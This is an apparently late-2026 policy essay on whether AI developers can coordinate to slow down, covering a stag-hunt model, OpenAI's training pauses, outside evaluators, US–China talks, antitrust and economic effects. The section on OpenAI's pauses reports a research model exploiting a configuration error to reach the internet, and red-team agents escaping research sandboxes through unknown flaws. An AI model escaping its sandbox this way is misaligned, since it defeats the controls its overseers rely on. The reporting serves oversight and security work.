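A company that chooses to slow down gives its customers much more time to switch to a competitor than Anthropic's customers had in June. The leading developers now say everyone would be safer if they all slowed down, but each fears being the only one to do it. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them runs off after a hare.

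### Why good intentions may not be enough

Suppose two developers each choose whether to slow down or race, with the outcomes scored using invented numbers. Each gets 4 if both slow down and 2 if both race. If only one slows down, it gets 0 and its rival gets 3. A developer that is sure its rival will slow down should slow down too, since 4 is more than 3, but if it is sure its rival will race, it should race, since 2 is more than 0.

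A developer usually can't be sure that its rival will slow down. If the rival slows down with probability q, slowing down is worth 4q on average and racing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), or q + 2, so slowing down is better only when q is above two thirds. Extra rivals make that threshold harder to reach. If a developer has four rivals, each independently 90% likely to slow down, the chance that all four will is about 66%, just below the threshold. If a single racer is enough to spoil the slowdown, the developer should race, even though all five would prefer to slow down together.

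| Situation | Both slow | It slows alone | It races alone | Both race | It should slow if the rival's chance of slowing exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic game | 4 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 67% |
| It has a large lead | 4 | 2.5 | 3 | 2 | 0% |
| Each can inspect the other | 4 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2 | 25% |
| Any racing risks an accident that hurts both | 4 | −1 | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| Winning the race is worth far more | 4 | 0 | 5 | 2 | Never |

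A developer with a large lead can slow down alone and stay ahead. Inspection helps because a developer that quickly discovers that a rival is racing can speed up again, which limits both its own loss and the rival's gain. Fear of an accident helps less in this example, because slowing down doesn't protect a developer from an accident its rival causes.

In the last row, racing is best whatever the rival does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it is roughly the game President Trump describes when he says that whoever wins AI wins. Inspection could still help if it cut the reward for racing alone from 5 to below 4, which would turn the game back into a stag hunt.

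### Nine hours in September

Dario Amodei published his call for pacing at 10 a.m. Eastern time on September 12. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) lists the times of the replies. Elon Musk, who heads SpaceX and its AI division, wrote an hour later that Amodei was right. Sam Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m., as did Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind at 7 p.m., who added that the details needed work.

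These endorsements are weak evidence of what the companies will do. The game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 that in a game like this, even a player who plans to race gains if the other slows down, and so has a reason to promise restraint. Musk announced a new AI company soon after signing the 2023 pause letter.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI has interrupted training twice. On August 7 it said it couldn't rule out that its Astra model had "critical" hacking abilities. Its safety framework then required it to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed the two-week pause in reinforcement learning that followed the Hugging Face break-in.

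That pause was partial. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) noted that smaller training runs continued while the largest planned ones stayed on hold. The new safeguards place a lasting demand on computing power, though. OpenAI estimated that its monitoring takes about 20% as much as the work it monitors.

In September a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models for 11 days, resuming on October 1, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. Some reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI then repaired. METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses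 in a separate review. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI told the two organizations it had repaired the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that they hadn't verified the repairs.

To OpenAI's credit, it made the first pause under commercial pressure. Liu (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, reported that OpenAI's second-quarter revenue of $6.7 billion had disappointed investors, while Anthropic had made more than $11.5 billion. Liu also relayed a suspicion that "safety" might become an excuse for training runs that go badly. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has paused for safety or because a run went badly.

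The pauses lasted 25 days in total, and OpenAI still launched GPT-6 in September. Sales surged and then stalled. By the end of November, OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion, nearly 20% below its internal forecast for the quarter, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). People familiar with the matter largely blamed a lacklustre GPT-6.2. The shortfall would make a third pause harder to explain to investors than the first two.

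OpenAI has also put more people on safety, and the working time it recorded on safety and alignment rose 77% from January to September, according to its *Research acceleration* (2026). It has been slower to honour Altman's September promise to give outside evaluators the same access as an employee. On November 16 it signed agreements with four organisations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the terms fall short of the promise. METR, for example, will examine only one training run. OpenAI describes that run as its largest reinforcement learning run to date, so the company has resumed scaling up, now with some outside scrutiny.

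### What the others have done

Anthropic has come closer to keeping its promise on evaluators. The METR researchers it admitted in October have company laptops and office space, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic can't block what they publish, but it can ask them to remove narrow categories of information, such as details of a model's architecture. The company has also delayed training its next model.

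METR separately found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, but this doesn't show that Anthropic broke its word. METR used data supplied between mid-August and late October, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, so its estimate mostly describes work done before Amodei's essay.

The redactions are a bigger problem for anyone trying to check the company's pace. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that explaining the speed-up would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). His concern is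 reasonable, although the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial position.

The clearest step Google and SpaceX have taken since September 12 is signing the White House Accord, which sets no limit on the pace of development.

### Washington and Beijing

The US and Chinese governments both rejected the call for a slowdown. Trump said a slowdown would let China catch up. Beijing called the proposal "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook", according to TechRadar's *Pacing the Frontier*. Amodei had made Beijing's response easy by writing in the same essay that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the world.

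Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington two weeks later. They set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other, but agreed on no safety rules for AI models. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes Trump as saying that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) likens the channel to a nuclear hotline. Washington and Moscow set up theirs in 1963 and didn't agree to limit their missiles until 1972.

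The talks have since made a little progress. On November 10, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). After the leaders met again in Shenzhen that month, Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

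ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) explains that Amodei had ranked possible agreements by difficulty. The easiest would ban a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. An agreement to test AI before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be hardest. Exchanging testing methods is useful preparation for a testing agreement, but it doesn't commit either country to testing anything.

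### How much time a lead can buy

Unless China slows down too, American companies can slow down only until Chinese ones catch up. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed, so this is also a fair estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. The estimate compares only released models, so it misses any that companies in either country have not released.

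If the American companies stopped completely and Chinese ones continued at their usual pace, the lead would last seven months. If the American companies slowed to half speed, it would last 14 months, but they would make only seven months' progress in that time. However they spread the slowdown, they can delay the frontier by at most seven months before a competitor catches up. Amodei hopes to gain a year or two, but on these figures a slowdown by American companies alone can't achieve that.

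Trump claimed in September that the United States was ahead by at least a year, perhaps a year and a half. If he is right, the country can slow down for longer than the measured gap suggests and still keep its lead.

The lag also limits what a pause can do about misuse. Suppose an open-weight model will match today's best closed model in seven months. Stopping work on the next closed model would not postpone that date unless the Chinese companies depend on American ones for their progress, which they may to some extent. In February 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot and two other Chinese companies of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to train their models on Claude's answers. If copying explains much of their progress, a pause would slow them too, and matching today's best closed model could take them more than seven months.

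Competition within the United States is tighter. In June, Anthropic led OpenAI on Epoch AI's index by only about three weeks of progress. Anthropic's six-week delay is short compared with the Chinese lag, but it could be long enough for OpenAI or Google to take first place.

### Restraint in China

Chinese developers have also shown some restraint. When Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, it said it had removed cyberattack material from the training data to limit misuse. The Next Web reported that this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, while the previous model had scored 33%. Moonshot therefore gave up about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model. It published the weights on November 4, so anyone with the right data can try to train the missing skill back in.

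This was a real sacrifice, and no treaty required it. But Moonshot held back one skill and didn't slow its general progress. By early December its model led the open-weight field on an index kept by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

On October 16 the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne reported that the draft would cover deploying restricted models abroad, but not foreigners' use of them through websites or apps. Preventing misuse is one of the draft's stated aims. The rules could eventually let Beijing hold back a dangerous open-weight model, which would lengthen the lag. But Beijing may not use them that way, since the draft exempts technology that is already public and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports.

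### When a safety agreement looks like a cartel

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If AI companies promised one another to delay their next models, customers would wait longer for better products, which is the kind of harm the law exists to prevent. Good motives may not protect the companies. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, and rejected its argument that competing on price would make buildings unsafe. The Justice Department has also treated an agreement to slow down a technology as an antitrust matter before, when it sued the big American carmakers in 1969 for agreeing to hold back pollution controls.

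Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), worked out how developers might stop together anyway. A developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities would stop training and releasing it. Other developers would then be told, and would pause work on similar models until everyone had suitable safeguards. They describe four versions:

- Each company pauses voluntarily, under public pressure. OpenAI's response to Astra was close to this, but its rivals didn't have to follow.
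- The companies agree in advance to pause together, which carries the most obvious antitrust risk.
- They all hire the same auditor, which tells the others when one company's model fails.
- A law requires the tests and the pauses.

Alaga and Schuett think a third party could ease the antitrust concerns, but it might not remove them, because courts can also punish competitors who coordinate through a middleman. In 2013 a federal court found that Apple had helped book publishers fix prices in this way. A law would solve the problem, but a government would have to be willing to pass it.

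Altman said in September that OpenAI didn't need an antitrust exemption before working on safety. The developer in the game wants a firm promise from its rival before slowing down, so Altman's statement doesn't help it.

### Checking that a rival has stopped

A company can easily announce a pause in one training run, but the pause is hard to interpret because the company may keep running smaller experiments or use the spare computing power to design its next model. An inspector would have to see all the company's large runs and what the freed chips were being used for.

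METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so in principle it could tell each company whether the other had stopped without revealing how either trains its models. But neither company has hired it to do that, and an inspector who sees only one run at OpenAI can't tell whether the work has moved to another run. Mowshowitz reports that Apollo Research, another of OpenAI's evaluators, can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Alaga and Schuett propose adding whistleblower programmes and giving the inspector a right to read documents, interview staff and attend meetings.

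Published records of pretraining loss would help outsiders see whether a company had slowed down, though only afterwards. There is hardly any inspection between the United States and China, and the technology they would need to monitor each other's data centres isn't ready.

### Evidence that would settle it

Restraint hasn't been tested very hard yet, because OpenAI's pauses were short and Anthropic's delay isn't over. If a rival releases a much stronger model before January and Anthropic still waits, that will be better evidence that restraint can survive competition than anything the companies said in September. If Anthropic starts early, the sceptics will have a good case.

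Companies that pause could publish the dates of the pause, a list of what stopped and what continued, and an evaluator's confirmation. Observers could then check whether rivals slowed down in response or used the time to catch up. Developers could also send the Justice Department a draft agreement and ask whether it would sue on antitrust grounds. The department has a procedure for such requests, and its answer would show how much of an obstacle antitrust law really is.

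The most useful number to track would be how far Chinese developers lag behind American ones, measured every month during a slowdown. If American companies slow down and the gap stays at about seven months, Chinese developers are probably following their lead, and the American companies could slow down for longer without losing their advantage. If the gap shrinks by a month for every month of progress the American companies give up, they will need an agreement with China before the gap closes.

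## What jumps do to research and investment

On the Monday after Dario Amodei called for a slower pace, investors sold shares in companies that make AI chips and bought shares in some companies that use them. Share prices react to news within minutes, but companies revise their spending plans only every few months, and changes in what students study take years to reach employers. If a jump has a lasting effect, it should show up in these slower measures.

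### Two bad days for chip shares

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, on January 20, 2025. A week later Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost about 17% of its market value in one day. The loss of nearly $600 billion was the largest any American company had suffered in a single day. Investors reasoned that if DeepSeek could build a leading model cheaply, its American rivals would need fewer chips.

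DeepSeek had published the low training cost with the base model a month earlier. Within ten days of the fall, Meta, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon had announced or confirmed plans to spend about $320 billion in 2025, mostly on data centres. Cheaper AI can increase demand for chips. If the price of a task falls by 90% and people run 20 times as many tasks, total spending doubles. Nvidia's shares fell again that spring, when tariffs brought down the whole market, but in July the company became the first worth $4 trillion.

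The reaction in September 2026 was smaller. Reuters' *Nasdaq drags on Wall St as AI slowdown fears hammer Nvidia, chipmakers* (2026) reported that Nvidia was down 3.2% in early trading and the main index of chip shares about 6%. Shares in SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, fell 10.7% in Tokyo, according to ETV Bharat, though Sam Altman had also just said OpenAI would probably delay its share sale.

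Shares in Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta rose. The analyst Gil Luria's explanation is that if progress slows, the big technology companies can stop building data centres and keep earning from the ones they have, whereas Nvidia depends on their spending (Roytburg 2026, *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*).

Oil prices jumped the same day and traders expected interest rates to rise, so AI can't explain the whole fall. The split between chipmakers and their customers is better evidence that investors were reacting to Amodei, because expensive oil and higher rates would tend to hurt both. The S&P 500 closed down only 0.48%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026).

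### Capital spending since then

Luria doubted that the AI companies were really slowing down, since none had announced a moratorium on training. Asianet Newsable reported that another analyst, Dan Ives, told investors the debate was unlikely to change the industry's plans to spend trillions of dollars.

So far Ives has been right. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta made more than $210 billion of capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. In late October they expected to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year, compared with $720–745 billion in July. Microsoft accounts for the reduction, which it blamed on late deliveries. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend $1 trillion in 2027, unless AI companies slow down significantly.

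The four companies' ability to pay for their investment has changed more than their plans. Their combined free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, fell to $62 billion over the past twelve months from $209 billion a year earlier. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports that Alphabet's shares fell more than 12% the day after its results, as investors sold shares in companies that could no longer fund their own growth. Investors had bid up Alphabet's shares in September, when it seemed the company might be able to spend less.

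### What the boom adds to GDP

The economist Jason Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy to estimate that building new data centres has raised GDP by only about 0.3%. GDP counts what a country produces itself, and Furman estimates that about 75% of data-centre investment goes on imports, according to IBTimes UK. A $100 million data centre therefore adds about $25 million to GDP at first. Some of that gain is then lost because the extra demand pushes up interest rates, so people build fewer houses.

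The stock market boom matters about as much, because shareholders feel richer and spend more. Together, the two have raised GDP by about 0.6%. Furman warns that the estimate comes from only one model and that a crash would reverse the gains faster than they arrived. The estimate also leaves out any increase in productivity, and he calls the signs of one "debatable and not large". *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), broadly agrees, concluding that AI has had a small effect on productivity so far and that the recent pickup probably has older causes.

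People have based major arguments on much shakier figures. In February, The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington* (2026) described estimates of AI's share of American growth in 2025 that ranged from 92% to "basically zero", largely because economists treated imports differently. President Trump and his advisers had used the high estimates to argue against regulation, while critics had used them as evidence that the economy was addicted to AI.

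### What young mathematicians say they will do

Researchers invest years of their lives instead of money, and they can't diversify. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) reports a survey in which three MIT doctoral students asked their peers how AI had affected their plans. Between September 17 and October 8, 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions replied, and 69.9% said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months.

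That figure is striking, but the survey didn't measure how much less likely people were to stay. Someone whose chance of staying fell from 90% to 85% counts the same as someone whose chance fell from 90% to 10%. The survey also spread through mailing lists and word of mouth, so people with strong feelings may have been more likely to answer. Its organisers call it an informal temperature check. On the other hand, the same survey might well have produced gloomier answers a month later, because nearly everyone answered before October 6, when OpenAI released more than 700 solutions to open problems. According to thezvi, these included 90 of the top 500, solved with an average of three hours of computing per question.

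The mood had been better in August. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* drew on interviews with more than 20 mathematicians in Philadelphia, many of whom were optimistic about what AI would do for their own work in the near future. Some were prominent professors, so the difference in mood may come from job security as much as from later news.

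*What Happens to Mathematicians When AI Can Do the Math?*, an essay from Washington University in St. Louis, proposes a fall in the number of people starting graduate school as a sign of lasting disruption, and suggests this might be five to seven years away. Funding could change sooner. One survey respondent imagined an administrator choosing between spending $2,000 on AI usage for a professor and $40,000 a year on a postdoc. If administrators choose the AI, young mathematicians will lose jobs whether or not it can do the work.

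### More papers and fewer programmers

Scientists in many fields post papers on the website arXiv before journals review them. ArXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026). The monthly total took eight years to double, then two years to double again. Since October 1, arXiv has limited everyone to two submissions a month as a stopgap while it improves its moderation. Submissions still rose to 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Such a cap restrains the most prolific authors, but it doesn't prevent growth that comes from many people each submitting one more paper than they used to.

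The growth looks lasting. Xataka's *El mayor repositorio científico del mundo ha colapsado tras recibir 40.000 pre-prints* (2026) reports 270,685 submissions from January to September, 30% more than in the same months of 2025, so September was not an isolated spike. But the count measures how much people write and is weak evidence of how much they discover. Avasthi (2026) objects that the cap ties the pace of science to the time volunteer moderators have. That is true, but papers that nobody has time to read also do little to advance science.

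Rembert reports in *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* that enrolment in American undergraduate computer science programmes fell by more than 12% this autumn and by 18.4% over two years. Those figures imply a fall of about 7% in the first year. The jumps of 2026 may have sped up the decline, but they can't have started it, because National Student Clearinghouse's *Spring Enrollment* (2026) had already recorded a fall of 8.4% at four-year institutions in the spring, when most students had enrolled before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview.

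Visa policy partly explains the decline in graduate programmes, which have lost 27.1% of their students in two years, most of them in the first of those years. It does not explain the undergraduate decline well, because foreign undergraduate numbers rose by 3.2% in autumn 2025, according to KIOS's *More students are going to college. Affordability and workforce training are factors* (2026), while computer science was already shrinking.

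Many students may have moved to related subjects. Higher Ed Dive's *Undergraduate enrollment inched up this fall, while master’s dips 3.7%* (2026) reports that engineering grew by more than 6%, though these are preliminary figures from 46% of institutions. The decline in computer science also started from a very high level. Jacobs's *Computer science enrollment falls across the University of California* reports that the university still had nearly twice as many computer science majors in autumn 2025 as ten years earlier.

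### Money and staff for AI safety

Figures on AI safety research are patchy and come mostly from the companies themselves. The usage credits Anthropic gave its partners in April went to software security, not alignment. Anthropic has since moved staff to safety work, and OpenAI's staff spend more time on it than they did in January, though much of that increase came before the September calls for pacing. Neither company's figures show what share of its effort goes to safety.

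The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic funder, has offered a prize of $5 million to $20 million for helping AI companies inspect one another, according to thezvi. The four big technology companies spend $20 million on capital investment about every 13 minutes. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October for what the company called a breach of trust, an account the researchers dispute.

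Safety work has probably grown this year, but it is too early to tell whether the growth will last. Anthropic could provide good evidence next autumn by publishing how many of the people it moved to safety work are still doing it.

### Four mistakes that recur

Researchers often chase the newest result. After DeepSeek trained R1 partly by rewarding it for correct answers, many groups rushed to publish variations on the method, often testing them only on Qwen, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao and colleagues reported that rewarding a Qwen model at random raised its score on a set of mathematics problems by about 21 percentage points, compared with 29 for correct rewards. Random rewards did little for models from other families, so some of the apparent discoveries had probably come from a quirk of Qwen. Researchers could have caught this early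 if they had made it a rule to repeat a fashionable result on a second family of models, and to include a control that ought to fail, before building on it.

People also leave fields that still need them. After the dot-com crash, the number of computer science bachelor's degrees awarded by American universities fell from about 59,000 in 2004 to about 38,000 in 2009. Demand for programmers then climbed for more than a decade. A student who starts a degree now will look for work in about four years, so students should consider what graduates are likely to be doing by then and ignore this year's vacancies. AI makes that harder to predict than a crash did, because systems such as Claude can write code themselves. Students who switch to engineering may be making a sensible bet. But mathematics will need people to understand and teach the new proofs even if AI finds most of them, and a department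 that stops admitting students can't quickly replace those people.

Investors made the third mistake with R1, when they judged a whole industry by one release. They expected AI companies to buy fewer chips, and those companies were due to announce their spending plans within days. An investor should decide in advance which figure would confirm such a theory, then wait for it. Waiting can be expensive if the theory is right, but in this case it would have taken ten days.

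The fourth mistake is to cut safety work when progress seems slow. In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured to a new team working on how to control superintelligence. It disbanded the team in May 2024, after both its leaders had left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". GPT-4 was more than a year old by then, and no released model was far ahead of it. Epoch AI now dates the speed-up in AI progress to April 2024, a month before the team was disbanded. Disagreements inside the company may have mattered more than the lull, but in either case a rule that fixed safety's share of staff and computing power for several years, with revisions only on dates set in advance, would have helped.

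### Dividing $100 million

Suppose a foundation has $100 million to spend on AI research in the year after a jump. The amounts below, in millions of dollars, are invented but follow from what the five camps want.

| Research | Mostly hype | Slow change | Move faster | Regulate or slow down | Prepare now | Equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent tests of announced gains | 35 | 15 | 5 | 20 | 20 | 19 |
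| Alternatives to large language models | 25 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 9 |
| Studies of how people and firms use AI | 15 | 30 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 13 |
| New capabilities and products | 5 | 15 | 50 | 0 | 5 | 15 |
| Defences against attacks and disease | 15 | 30 | 15 | 15 | 25 | 20 |
| Alignment and control | 5 | 5 | 15 | 45 | 10 | 16 |
| Tools for checking agreements | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Held back until more is known | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 3 |

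The five camps disagree most about how much to spend on new capabilities, with proposals ranging from nothing to half the budget. But all of them would spend at least $15 million on defences and at least $5 million each on testing, studies of how AI is used, and alignment. The foundation can commit that $30 million immediately, before it knows whether the jump was real.

A foundation that found all five positions equally plausible might spend the averages in the last column. If the jump then lowers its confidence in the sceptics from 20% to 10%, and raises its confidence in those who want rules or a slowdown from 20% to 30%, spending on alignment rises from $16 million to $20 million, and spending on tools for checking agreements rises from $5 million to $6.5 million. Even this large change of mind moves only $5.5 million. A funder that moves half its budget after one release is probably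 overreacting, unless it was badly wrong beforehand.

Averaging works less well for a small funder, because some projects need a minimum amount of money to achieve anything. A funder with $2 million would do better to choose one or two rows that other funders neglect.
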